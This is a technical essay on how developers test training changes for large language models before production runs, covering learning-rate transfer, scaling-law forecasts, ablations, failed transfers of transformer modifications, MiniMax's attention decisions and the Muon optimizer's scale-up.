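In the small model's hidden layers, σ√n = 0.02 × 32 = 0.64 and ηn = 0.0004 × 1,024 ≈ 0.41. The large model has the same values, since σ√n = 0.01 × 64 and ηn = 0.0001 × 4,096. Without the rescaling, the large model's values would be 1.28 and 1.64.

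Transferring the learning rate can save a lot of compute. Trying nine learning rates on each of the three rungs from 10²⁰ to 10²² takes about 10²³ operations, or 5% of the 2 × 10²⁴ it takes to train the largest K2-Horizon model. Searching only on the bottom rung and using the result on the other two takes 1.2 × 10²², or 0.6%.

The basic theory covers only width, but a real ladder also changes the number of layers, the batch size and the number of tokens. In Hugging Face's comparison of published recipes, for example, DeepSeek trained an early 7-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.00042 and a 67-billion-parameter one with 0.00032, but it also doubled the batch size for the larger model, so the effect of model size alone is unclear.

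Weight decay is also a problem, because cutting the learning rate η to a quarter cuts the decay to a quarter unless the developer raises the decay coefficient λ. The derivation also assumes that steps are roughly equal in size, as they are in AdamW, so a new optimizer needs its own rule. When Moonshot AI scaled up Muon, for example, it had to match the size of updates across different kinds of weights.

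Developers can check whether the best learning rate transfers across model sizes by repeating the search at two or three widths. If the best rate still changes with width after rescaling, they have to fit a trend or tune the rate separately at each model size. A technique that works only within a narrow band of learning rates is a poor candidate even if its best result is excellent, because a search at full size would take too much compute.

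### Fitting a curve

With results from several rungs, a developer can fit a scaling law to each recipe and extend both curves to the size of the production run. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes how Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas tested the accuracy of such forecasts. They collected 485 models from 40 families, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, and compared the predictions with the losses of larger existing models. They concluded that random variation between seeds makes about 4% the best error one can expect, and that forecasts with errors of up to 20% are still useful for making decisions.

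But a 4% error is large compared with the effect of most techniques. In the first section's example, a multiplier of 1.67 lowered the loss by only about 1%. A developer therefore learns more from the gap between two curves than from either curve's forecast. If both recipes use the same data, sizes and seeds, many of the errors will be common to both and will cancel, though only partly. The gap also becomes less certain the further the curves extend.

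"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" suggests starting with five models of different sizes and using the losses from intermediate checkpoints, except those from the first 10 billion tokens, which are too noisy. It also suggests training the target model on about 30% of its data and extrapolating from there. For a production run, this would be far too expensive a way to test one technique, but it is a good way to forecast the result of a run already under way.

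A useful safeguard is to leave the largest test model out of the fit and predict its loss in advance. If the baseline's loss matches its prediction but the variant's loss is well above its own, the variant's gain is probably shrinking with scale, and the developer should drop the variant or test it at another model size.

### Testing the accepted changes together

Hugging Face adds each successful change to the baseline and tests the next one against the new version. This accounts for changes already accepted, but the outcome depends on the order of testing. If two techniques fix the same problem, the one the team tests first gets nearly all the credit.

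When there is enough compute, the team suggests a leave-one-out analysis, which means training a model with all the accepted changes and then training it again without each one in turn. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 runs, but leave-one-out takes only 11. If the model does just as well without a technique, the technique is redundant, and the developer can drop it to avoid the risk. If the model does better without it, the technique conflicts with another. Gundlach and colleagues measured overlap among well-known improvements, which suggests that such redundancy is common.

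### The fault that SmolLM3's tests missed

The loss curve looked good at the start of SmolLM3's main run, but the benchmark scores were lower than the team expected. The team had kept scores from intermediate checkpoints of SmolLM2, its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, and could see that the new model was doing no better than the old one had at similar points.

The cause was an error in tensor parallelism, a method that splits each matrix of weights across several GPUs. Each GPU generates the random starting weights for its own part, and it needs a different seed from the others so that the parts don't start out identical. A seeding mistake gave half of SmolLM3's weights improper starting values. The team restarted the run after 1 trillion tokens, reasoning that the model would otherwise have ended up about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost.

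The standard ablations could not have revealed the error, because their 1-billion-parameter models fit on one GPU and were trained without tensor parallelism. Even if the faulty code had run, an ablation might have missed the error, since both models would have had the same bad start and the difference between them might have looked normal. Only a comparison with a model from outside the experiment exposed the problem. Argonne's 50-step check might not have helped either, because it detects changes in the software and this error may have been there from the beginning.

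The restart and the debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as much as the main run. The ablations used another 115,200, or 42% of the main run. There were more than 100 ablations, so each used at most about 0.4% on average, compared with the ceiling of 8% for one technique.

### De-risking runs and the preparation of GPT-4.5

A de-risking run is meant to catch faults like SmolLM3's by training a large model with the whole new recipe on the software and hardware that the production run will use. A run a tenth as large as a $500 million production run would cost $50 million, more than the $40 million worth spending on the single technique in the break-even example, so it makes sense only if it tests many changes at once. By then, the developer should know roughly what each change contributes and is looking mainly for instability, slow training and a loss above the forecast. Any of these could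 be a reason to remove a technique, if the team can work out which technique caused the problem.

OpenAI started work on GPT-4.5 about a year before the production run, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the April 2025 discussion. In an excerpt that Glenn Lockwood published, a team member said, "We had a number of very large de-risking runs." OpenAI has not said how many runs it did or how large they were.

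The fullest description of the method is in a less reliable source, *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consulting company's article written with the help of AI. *Behind GPT-4.5* reports that the team started with GPT-4's configuration, which was stable and familiar, and added new elements one at a time, checking that each gain persisted as the models grew. Deciphr AI's summary also mentions careful sequencing and studies of whether benefits persist with scale. Hamamoto adds that one large de-risking run, six to nine months before the main run, tested whether the model's design and the computing systems worked well together. OpenAI had good reason to check this, because GPT-4.5 needed more chips than any single cluster could provide, and Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that the team could not have trained it on the software used for GPT-4.

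To compare recipes, the team needed text that the model had never seen. One member explained in Lockwood's excerpts that if the test resembles the training data, a change that only helps a model memorize will seem to make it smarter. The team's favorite test was OpenAI's own code, and its members joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). Patel and colleagues reported that this code included copies of public code. The team still called it their best test after the run, and it may well have been once they had removed the copies.

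Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview reported by The Decoder that OpenAI predicted GPT-4.5's performance from all the models it had trained before. Hours before the release, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was proof that "we can continue the scaling paradigm." Chen had an interest in promoting the model that day, but members of the team also said in April that its loss had scaled predictably. If they are right, GPT-4.5 probably came close to its predicted loss and disappointed people for other reasons, such as its cost and its weakness at coding. A series of smaller test runs that measured only loss would not have predicted that disappointment.

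### The decision, and changes after the start

Tests never remove all the risk, so the developer has to weigh what remains against what it would lose by leaving the technique out. That loss is often modest. In the break-even example, postponing a technique until the next run gives up a saving of $50 million but gives the team months for further tests. Postponing the whole run is a bigger step, since a new cluster may already be available. OpenAI's team said it almost always starts a run with many unresolved issues and tries not to delay "unreasonably".

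One of those issues was a crash that would have been easy to ignore because it occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps of the GPT-4.5 run. The engineers voted on several theories about the cause, and the correct one got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in torch.sum, a function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used library that OpenAI's software depends on. OpenAI mostly used its own code for heavy calculations and PyTorch's for unimportant corner cases, and the bug was in a part of the function that few users reach. According to Hamamoto, it caused incorrect memory access with certain data. Fixing it also resolved several other problems that had seemed unrelated. A short test could easily have missed a crash this rare. If it occurs on average once in 1,000 steps, a 50-step test has about a 5% chance of detecting it.

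The team also improved the training while it was under way, and some changes helped more than expected. At one point the projected time to finish was two years, but it fell as engineers solved the problems. Chen described stopping, analyzing and restarting a run as a normal part of developing all of OpenAI's foundation models.

Changes made during a run are harder to evaluate than those tested beforehand, because there is no second full-size model training without them for comparison. A team can go back to a checkpoint and train briefly with and without the change, but this shows only the immediate effect. The signals are also noisy, and one team member compared interpreting them to "reading tea leaves". In the GPT-4.5 run, about half the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

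## Why gains on small models can vanish on large ones

A technique can pass every test on small models and still fail to improve the production run. Some apparent gains come from an unfair test, and a fairer one would have shown no gain at any model size. Other gains are real but shrink as models grow, or come with damage that the tests did not measure.

Researchers have known for years that most published improvements help little or not at all when somebody else tries them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google, 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase, comparing each with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. The successful ones were mostly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or techniques that came from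 the codebase the team was using. To rule out programming mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the versions were correct. Two of the small, helpful changes, an activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler kind of normalization, are now standard in language models.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to measure chance variation. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is about 62%, so they also applied a stricter threshold. Six changes looked better than the baseline across 12 benchmarks, but only two passed the stricter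 threshold, and one of those two failed to train at all at 3 billion parameters.

### Badly tuned baselines

The best evidence on tuning comes from research on optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) lists ten optimizers whose inventors claimed they trained models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Few developers had adopted any of them. The Stanford team suspected that the comparisons were unfair and tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, with much more careful tuning.

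They trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The shortest runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, and others used two, four or eight times as many. The tuning had three phases:

1. In six of the smaller settings, the team started from each optimizer's published hyperparameters and varied one at a time over a grid. It kept a new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and stopped when no further change helped. For AdamW on a 300-million-parameter model, a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.263.
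2. Many hyperparameters had one value that worked almost as well as the best in all six settings, so the team fixed those. It tuned the others again in six larger settings.
3. A search at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute. For each remaining hyperparameter h, the team fitted a formula to the 12 tuned values, with N parameters and D tokens, and extrapolated:

h(N, D) = αN^(−A) D^(−B) + β

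To check the formula, the team ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

AdamW was a much stronger baseline than the earlier papers had suggested. Many of them had used a recipe from GPT-3. On a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only that recipe's learning rate made training with AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as most of the improvements claimed for other optimizers. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately.

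Comparing two optimizers at the same settings can be unfair. The Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so testing both at 0.1 would handicap Lion.

Better tuning does not make every technique work. Narang and colleagues made a special effort to tune the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss was 2.40 with the standard settings, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. They tried 25 other configurations, but according to Zhao and colleagues, 23 of them still did worse than the baseline.

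### Rankings that change late in training

Developers lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and this can change which of two optimizers has the lower loss. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this period. This is probably because large steps keep the weights jumping around a good solution, which adds more loss with some optimizers than with others. Smaller steps remove this extra loss. A team that compares checkpoints halfway through a run may therefore pick the wrong optimizer.

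The ranking of optimizers also changes with the length of the run. In a parallel study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. In their shortest runs with small batches, six optimizers beat AdamW, and a version of Muon was best. In longer runs, AdamW rose to second place, behind AdEMAMix. Wen and colleagues found a similar reversal among the matrix-based optimizers. Muon was best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160.

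Production runs can be far longer than any of these tests. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. The longest runs by Wen and colleagues used 320 tokens per parameter, and Hugging Face's full-size ablations, with 100 billion tokens, used only 33. A short test on a full-size model removes the uncertainty about model size but not about training length.

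### Gains that change with size

Some designs are better on small models and worse on large ones. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored slightly higher than the ordinary transformer at the two smallest sizes on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. At the largest size it scored 78.3 and the ordinary transformer scored 81.5, even though the Evolved Transformer used slightly more computation per pass.

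The Performer, which uses an approximate form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, improved very little with size. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters lowered its loss by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer scaled best of the ten architectures, although it was not always the best at a given size.

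Wen and colleagues found a less dramatic version of this problem in Muon:

| Parameters | Training tokens | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2 billion | 3.529 | 3.464 | 0.065 |
| 130 million | 21 billion | 3.262 | 3.240 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 3.264 | 3.224 | 0.040 |
| 300 million | 48 billion | 3.043 | 3.032 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 10 billion | 3.110 | 3.073 | 0.037 |
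| 520 million | 85 billion | 2.913 | 2.900 | 0.013 |

Differences in loss between optimizers shrink in longer runs, but the loss curve also flattens, so each further reduction takes more tokens. A smaller difference in loss can therefore represent an equal or larger speedup. The matrix-based optimizers' speedup, measured by the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, grew with longer training but shrank with larger models, from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW. Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, against 67.15% for AdamW.

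It is tempting to extend this trend. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the two speedups is

speedup(N) = 1.1 − 0.28 log₁₀(N / 1.2)

with N in billions of parameters. It reaches 1, meaning no gain, just below 3 billion. A developer that trusted the line would never use Muon in a large run.

But the line depends on two rounded numbers. If the true speedup at 1.2 billion parameters were 1.15, the line would reach 1 at about 5 billion, and if it were 1.05, below 2 billion. The choice of a straight line matters even more. The gain fell fourfold, from 40% to 10%, over a twelvefold increase in size. If it kept falling fourfold with each twelvefold increase, it would be 2.5% at 14 billion parameters and would never reach zero. The straight line also gives absurd results for much larger models. At 375 billion parameters, the size of the K2 flagship, it predicts a speedup of 0.4, which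 means Muon would need two and a half times as much computation as AdamW.

Wen and colleagues made a better extrapolation by fitting a formula for the loss, based on both model size and training length, to 16 runs. It predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Their published coefficients give losses of about 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit, which is 0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW. The fits also give different loss floors, 1.81 for Muon and 1.73 for AdamW. The floor should depend mostly on the text, so the runs were probably too few or too small to determine it.

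Poor tuning might also explain the decline. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned several optimizers at 190 million parameters and used scaling rules to set the hyperparameters for larger models. Muon, Soap and an older optimizer called Shampoo all stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters.

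Under muP, AdamW's learning rate for the hidden layers falls as the model gets wider, but Muon's stays the same when those layers are square, because Muon already controls the size of each update to a whole matrix. With both optimizers, the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights should fall with width. When Qiu and colleagues used AdamW's learning-rate rule for Muon, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1. A team that made this mistake would see the gain vanish as models grew, and might attribute that to the optimizer instead of the learning rate.

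Wen and colleagues avoided that mistake by fitting separate rules for each optimizer. But they checked their predictions at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been slightly off at that size. Qiu and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models and found no better settings, but they trained for only 20 tokens per parameter. The models in both studies were far smaller than production models, and Qiu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to expect the decline to continue in a straight line. Moonshot and DeepSeek have since used Muon successfully in models with a trillion parameters or more, although this does not establish how much it saved.

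Gains can also grow with model size. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers needed about 8 times less computation than LSTMs to reach one loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They project a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets. By contrast, the combined gain from several refinements to the transformer since 2017 stayed about the same at every size they tested. The projections are rough because the models were tiny, but if they are even roughly right, early tests on small models would have greatly understated the transformer's advantage.

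Small runs have also misled developers about how to divide their compute. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of the test models, and partly to not counting some parameters and using the same warm-up for every model. The two rules nearly agree at small scale, so the mistake mattered only as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, correcting it was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute.

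König and colleagues stress that more small runs cannot remove this uncertainty, because only a larger run can test whether a pattern continues. Predictions from small runs have often succeeded. DeepSeek, for example, predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models that used a thousandth of the compute. But König and colleagues note that predictions fail especially often across different recipes, which developers must compare when choosing a technique. Developers also cannot use small models to study an ability that appears only above a certain size.

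### Interactions between changes

A gain can also disappear when another part of the recipe changes, even if the model stays the same size. One example is Sophia, an optimizer introduced in 2023. Its inventors reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW, whose learning rate they had tuned properly. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which, according to Wen and colleagues, made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

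Batch size may explain some of the disagreement between the two large optimizer studies. Semenov and colleagues ranked AdEMAMix and MARS first at 720 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues found Muon better than MARS. Wen and colleagues note that the other team did its most careful tuning with batches of at most about 100,000 tokens, while their own batches had at least 400,000. They argue that MARS and AdEMAMix reduce gradient noise, which helps most when batches are small. This doesn't fit MARS well, since Semenov and colleagues found that it did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones. Wen and colleagues' other explanation, that they tested higher learning rates and tuned Muon's more thoroughly, seems stronger. The K2 flagship's batches were far larger than those in either study.

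Techniques can also interfere with each other. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at 1.2 billion parameters, normalizing the queries and keys in attention raised the average benchmark score by 0.5 percentage points. A method for ignoring distracting tokens raised it by 0.4, but the two together raised it by only 0.2. Scores varied by about 0.2 points between seeds, so the smaller combined gain could be chance, but it resembles the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

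HybridNorm probably failed at 3 billion parameters because of how it interacted with the depth of the network. It normalizes the output of each feed-forward network instead of the input, which can let the values passed from layer to layer grow. Training was stable with 24 layers, but with 28 wider layers and the same learning rate, it broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds. A lower learning rate might have prevented this, but the team deliberately kept the recipe fixed.

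All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed, with Softpick falling from first at 1.2 billion to sixth. This suggests that smaller tests are better for finding changes that help than for choosing the best one. Even that conclusion is tentative, because the team trained only one baseline at the larger size. If that run had a random seed that gave an unusually poor result, all seven changes would look better than they were.

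Small tests may also lead developers to reject good techniques. HyperConnections and Moonshot's AttnRes did badly at 1.2 billion parameters, though both had worked well for their inventors in much larger mixture-of-experts models. Zhao and colleagues tested simplified or different versions and did not tune them individually, so the results don't contradict each other. Hugging Face's rule is that a change which hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one. This is safe only if developers test the same version on the small model and tune it properly.

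### Tests that miss a lost ability

All of these comparisons can mislead if they measure only loss. Tay and colleagues tested the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers. Its largest version had the same loss, 1.61, as an ordinary transformer a quarter of its size, but it scored 68.0 on the SuperGLUE benchmark, against 78.3 for the smaller model.

Zhao and colleagues found an even larger mismatch when they replaced softmax in attention with a function that scores each token separately, so that the weights no longer add up to one. The loss rose by 2.4% and the average benchmark score fell by 16 points. AttnRes raised the loss by 13%, but its score fell by only 6 points. A developer would probably reject a change that raised the loss by 2.4% anyway, but couldn't tell from the loss how much damage it had done, and would wrongly judge AttnRes to be the more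 harmful change.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax had the same problem with benchmarks. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model alternated ordinary attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. Instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones, linear attention keeps a running summary. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update as

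Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the new token's key and value, S is a matrix of fixed size, and γ is slightly less than one. Processing another token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but the summary retains older information less precisely. If γ is 0.999 (an invented value), a token keeps 37% of its original weight after 1,000 further tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The layers with full attention can still access any earlier token exactly, and MiniMax hoped that a few such layers would be enough.

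The early tests supported this. Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of the company's next model, M2, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025) that small hybrid models did as well as models with full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, then the usual tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long texts. At a larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks," in which a model has to find one piece of information to know what to look for next. The company's accounts of M2 give no scores for this finding, so outsiders can't judge how large the deficits were.

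A theoretical result gives reason to expect this weakness. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, for a formal version of the task, a block with a single full-attention layer needs capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. Adding more of the layers that use less compute does not remove this limit. The result does not show where the limit would matter in a real model, but it fits MiniMax's experience.

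MiniMax then designed new tests for multi-hop reasoning and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the team did not know whether these tests would still predict real performance at a larger scale. Sun wrote, "Who knows. We haven't run those experiments yet." Harder tasks also require more compute to distinguish a real difference from noise.

For M2, which has about 230 billion parameters, MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention in some of the layers. It took models with full attention and continued their pretraining with windows, for up to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) includes these results, with the last two rows measured after fine-tuning:

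| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation learned from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

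A team that used only the first three tests would have seen no reason to reject the windows. Some later scores favored them, including one for customer service in retail (67.5 against 62.3). The damage was mostly on long texts, where efficient attention saves the most computation. MiniMax was building M2 to work as an agent, writing code and using tools over many steps, so it chose full attention for every layer.

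MiniMax had practical reasons as well as concerns about quality. Software for linear attention was less mature, and the method was more sensitive to low-precision numbers. The company had already run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on an earlier model, M1. Sun thought these problems could be solved, but in 2025 they reduced the savings MiniMax could expect.

### Hybrid models that did scale

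Some people online took MiniMax's decision as proof that efficient attention could not work in large models. tscholak, whose team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had never said this. Sun had begun the earlier post by saying that the company was still working on the idea.

It is risky to generalize from the sliding-window experiments. Sun reported that some of the model's attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) learn early in pretraining to retrieve distant information, and that later training can hardly change them. MiniMax added the windows after these heads had formed. A model trained with windows from the start might learn to put retrieval in the layers that keep full attention. In König and colleagues' terms, MiniMax tested a proxy treatment, meaning that it used a model of the right size but made the change with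 less compute than a new production run would have needed.

Details of the design also matter. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that combines sliding windows and full attention with a learned "sink". Ordinary softmax forces the attention weights to add up to one, even if nothing in the window is relevant. The sink can absorb some of that weight, so a token can attend to almost nothing. Xiaomi found that hybrids with a sink matched or beat versions with full attention throughout. Sun has denied that sinks caused MiniMax's failure, and M2's developers had tried adding special sink tokens, so the cause may have been something else.

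Developers have since used efficient attention in much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4, which uses compressed attention. MiniMax had gone back to full attention for M2, but VentureBeat reported that the company's next model, M3, would use sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected parts of the text. According to the reference list in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), MiniMax announced M3 in June 2026 with a context of one million tokens, about eight months after explaining its choice of full attention for M2.

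## How the Muon optimizer reached trillion-parameter runs

Muon first appeared in 2024 in a contest to train very small models quickly. By July 2025 Moonshot had used it to train a trillion-parameter model, although the most careful small-scale comparison found it only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The record of how developers scaled it up is unusually complete and includes faults that appeared only as the models grew.

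### A speed contest for small models

Keller Jordan, who led Muon's development, also started the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. According to *Muon optimizer*, the description of his software package, Muon improved the record for matching GPT-2 small by a factor of 1.35 and cut the record for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 GPU.

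In a contest like this, a new optimizer can't easily win just because the old one was badly tuned. If AdamW could have done better with other settings, a rival could have found them and taken the record. Jordan has said of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns," as quoted by the blogger varunneal. Contestants have since cut the record from 45 minutes to about 2.2, partly by refining Muon. The company Prime Intellect has also set AI agents to work on the contest. The agents were very good at searching through optimizers and settings but needed human records to build on.

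However, a run that lasts minutes can't reveal a problem that builds up over trillions of tokens, and Muon had at least one.

### What Muon does to an update

AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights W at a time. At each step it adds the new gradient G to a running total M, called the momentum, and replaces M with a more balanced matrix O before changing the weights:

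M ← μM + G

O ≈ UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

W ← W − ηO

The middle line uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation Vᵀ, a stretch Σ along perpendicular directions, and another rotation U (either rotation may include a reflection). The singular values are the amounts of stretch. Muon drops Σ, which sets every singular value to 1.

Take M = [8 −3; 3 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. Its singular values are 9 and 1. It stretches an input in the direction (3, −1) by a factor of nine and leaves the length of an input in the direction (1, 3) unchanged. An update proportional to M would therefore change the layer's response to the first direction nine times as fast. Muon would use

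UVᵀ = [0.8 −0.6; 0.6 0.8]

which treats the two directions equally. The weight in the bottom right corner has no momentum of its own, yet it moves as far as any other. If the gradients had been steady, AdamW would have divided each entry by its own size and used roughly [1 −1; 1 0], whose singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. This is more balanced than M but still favors one direction.

Computing the decomposition exactly for every matrix at every step would be slow. Muon approximates the result with Newton-Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication, an operation that GPUs do very quickly. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √82, to get X. It then repeats

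X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each pass leaves U and V unchanged and turns every singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. In the example the two values change like this:

| Pass | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

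Five passes reduce a ratio of nine to one to nearly one to one. The values never settle at 1, because Jordan chose coefficients that raise small values quickly. This seems to matter little. When Moonshot tried ten passes, the result was more accurate but the model was no better, so it went back to five.

### Moonlight and the missing weight decay

Moonshot's researchers tested Muon at a larger scale and published the results in February 2025. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as they trained larger models on more text. The weights and the layers' outputs kept growing, beyond the range in which 16-bit numbers are precise. The team added weight decay, which Jordan's original version lacked, and tested it on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount.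 Muon with weight decay learned more slowly at first than Muon without it, but finished with a lower loss than both that version and AdamW.

The other problem was the size of the steps. Suppose a weight matrix has A rows and B columns. After Muon's treatment it has min(A, B) singular values, all equal to 1, and the squares of its AB entries add up to the number of singular values. The typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry is therefore

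√(min(A, B) / AB) = 1 / √max(A, B)

In the 2×2 example this is 1/√2, or 0.71. For a matrix with 7,168 rows or columns, the width of Kimi K2, it is only 0.012. AdamW's updates typically have a size of 0.2 to 0.4 before the learning rate scales them, so a developer who switched to Muon and kept the old learning rate would train at least 17 times too slowly. Layers of different shapes would also learn at different speeds. Moonshot's correction makes the typical size 0.2 for every shape:

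W ← W − η [ 0.2 √max(A, B) · O + λW ]

To check that shape matters, the team used a model whose feed-forward matrices were four times as wide as they were tall. The loss on held-out text was 2.812 with one scaling factor for all matrices and 2.789 with the factor adjusted to each matrix.

With this correction, a developer can reuse the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned for AdamW, so trying Muon takes much less tuning. The correction also made Moonshot's comparison fairer to AdamW than most. The team searched for AdamW's best settings and used the same ones for Muon without a separate search, so extra tuning can't explain Muon's advantage. Results from Qiu and colleagues suggest that these settings may not have been the best for Muon at every model width.

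### How large was the gain?

Moonshot trained five pairs of models, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and concluded that Muon needed only about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. The fitted curves are

Muon: L(C) = 2.506 C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L(C) = 2.608 C^(−0.054)

The losses are plausible if C is measured in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The curves then give a multiplier of about 2 for the largest test models. But AdamW's exponent is slightly larger, so Muon's predicted advantage shrinks with scale. The same curves give a multiplier of about 1.4 for Kimi K2's pretraining, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Rounding in the two exponents alone could put that multiplier anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7. Moonshot therefore could not conclude from its data that Muon would halve the compute needed to train a trillion-parameter model.

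The team also ran a larger test. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. For comparison, the team trained a twin that differed only in using AdamW, and tested both after 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Benchmark | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
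| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |

The Muon model did better than the AdamW model on most tests, particularly programming. The team trained each model only once and compared them before the final fall in the learning rate, which Wen and colleagues found can change the ranking of optimizers. Still, few published comparisons of optimizers have used so much text. The AdamW run took about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or half a percent of what Moonshot later used to pretrain Kimi K2. That seems a reasonable amount of compute for testing a change that affects the whole run.

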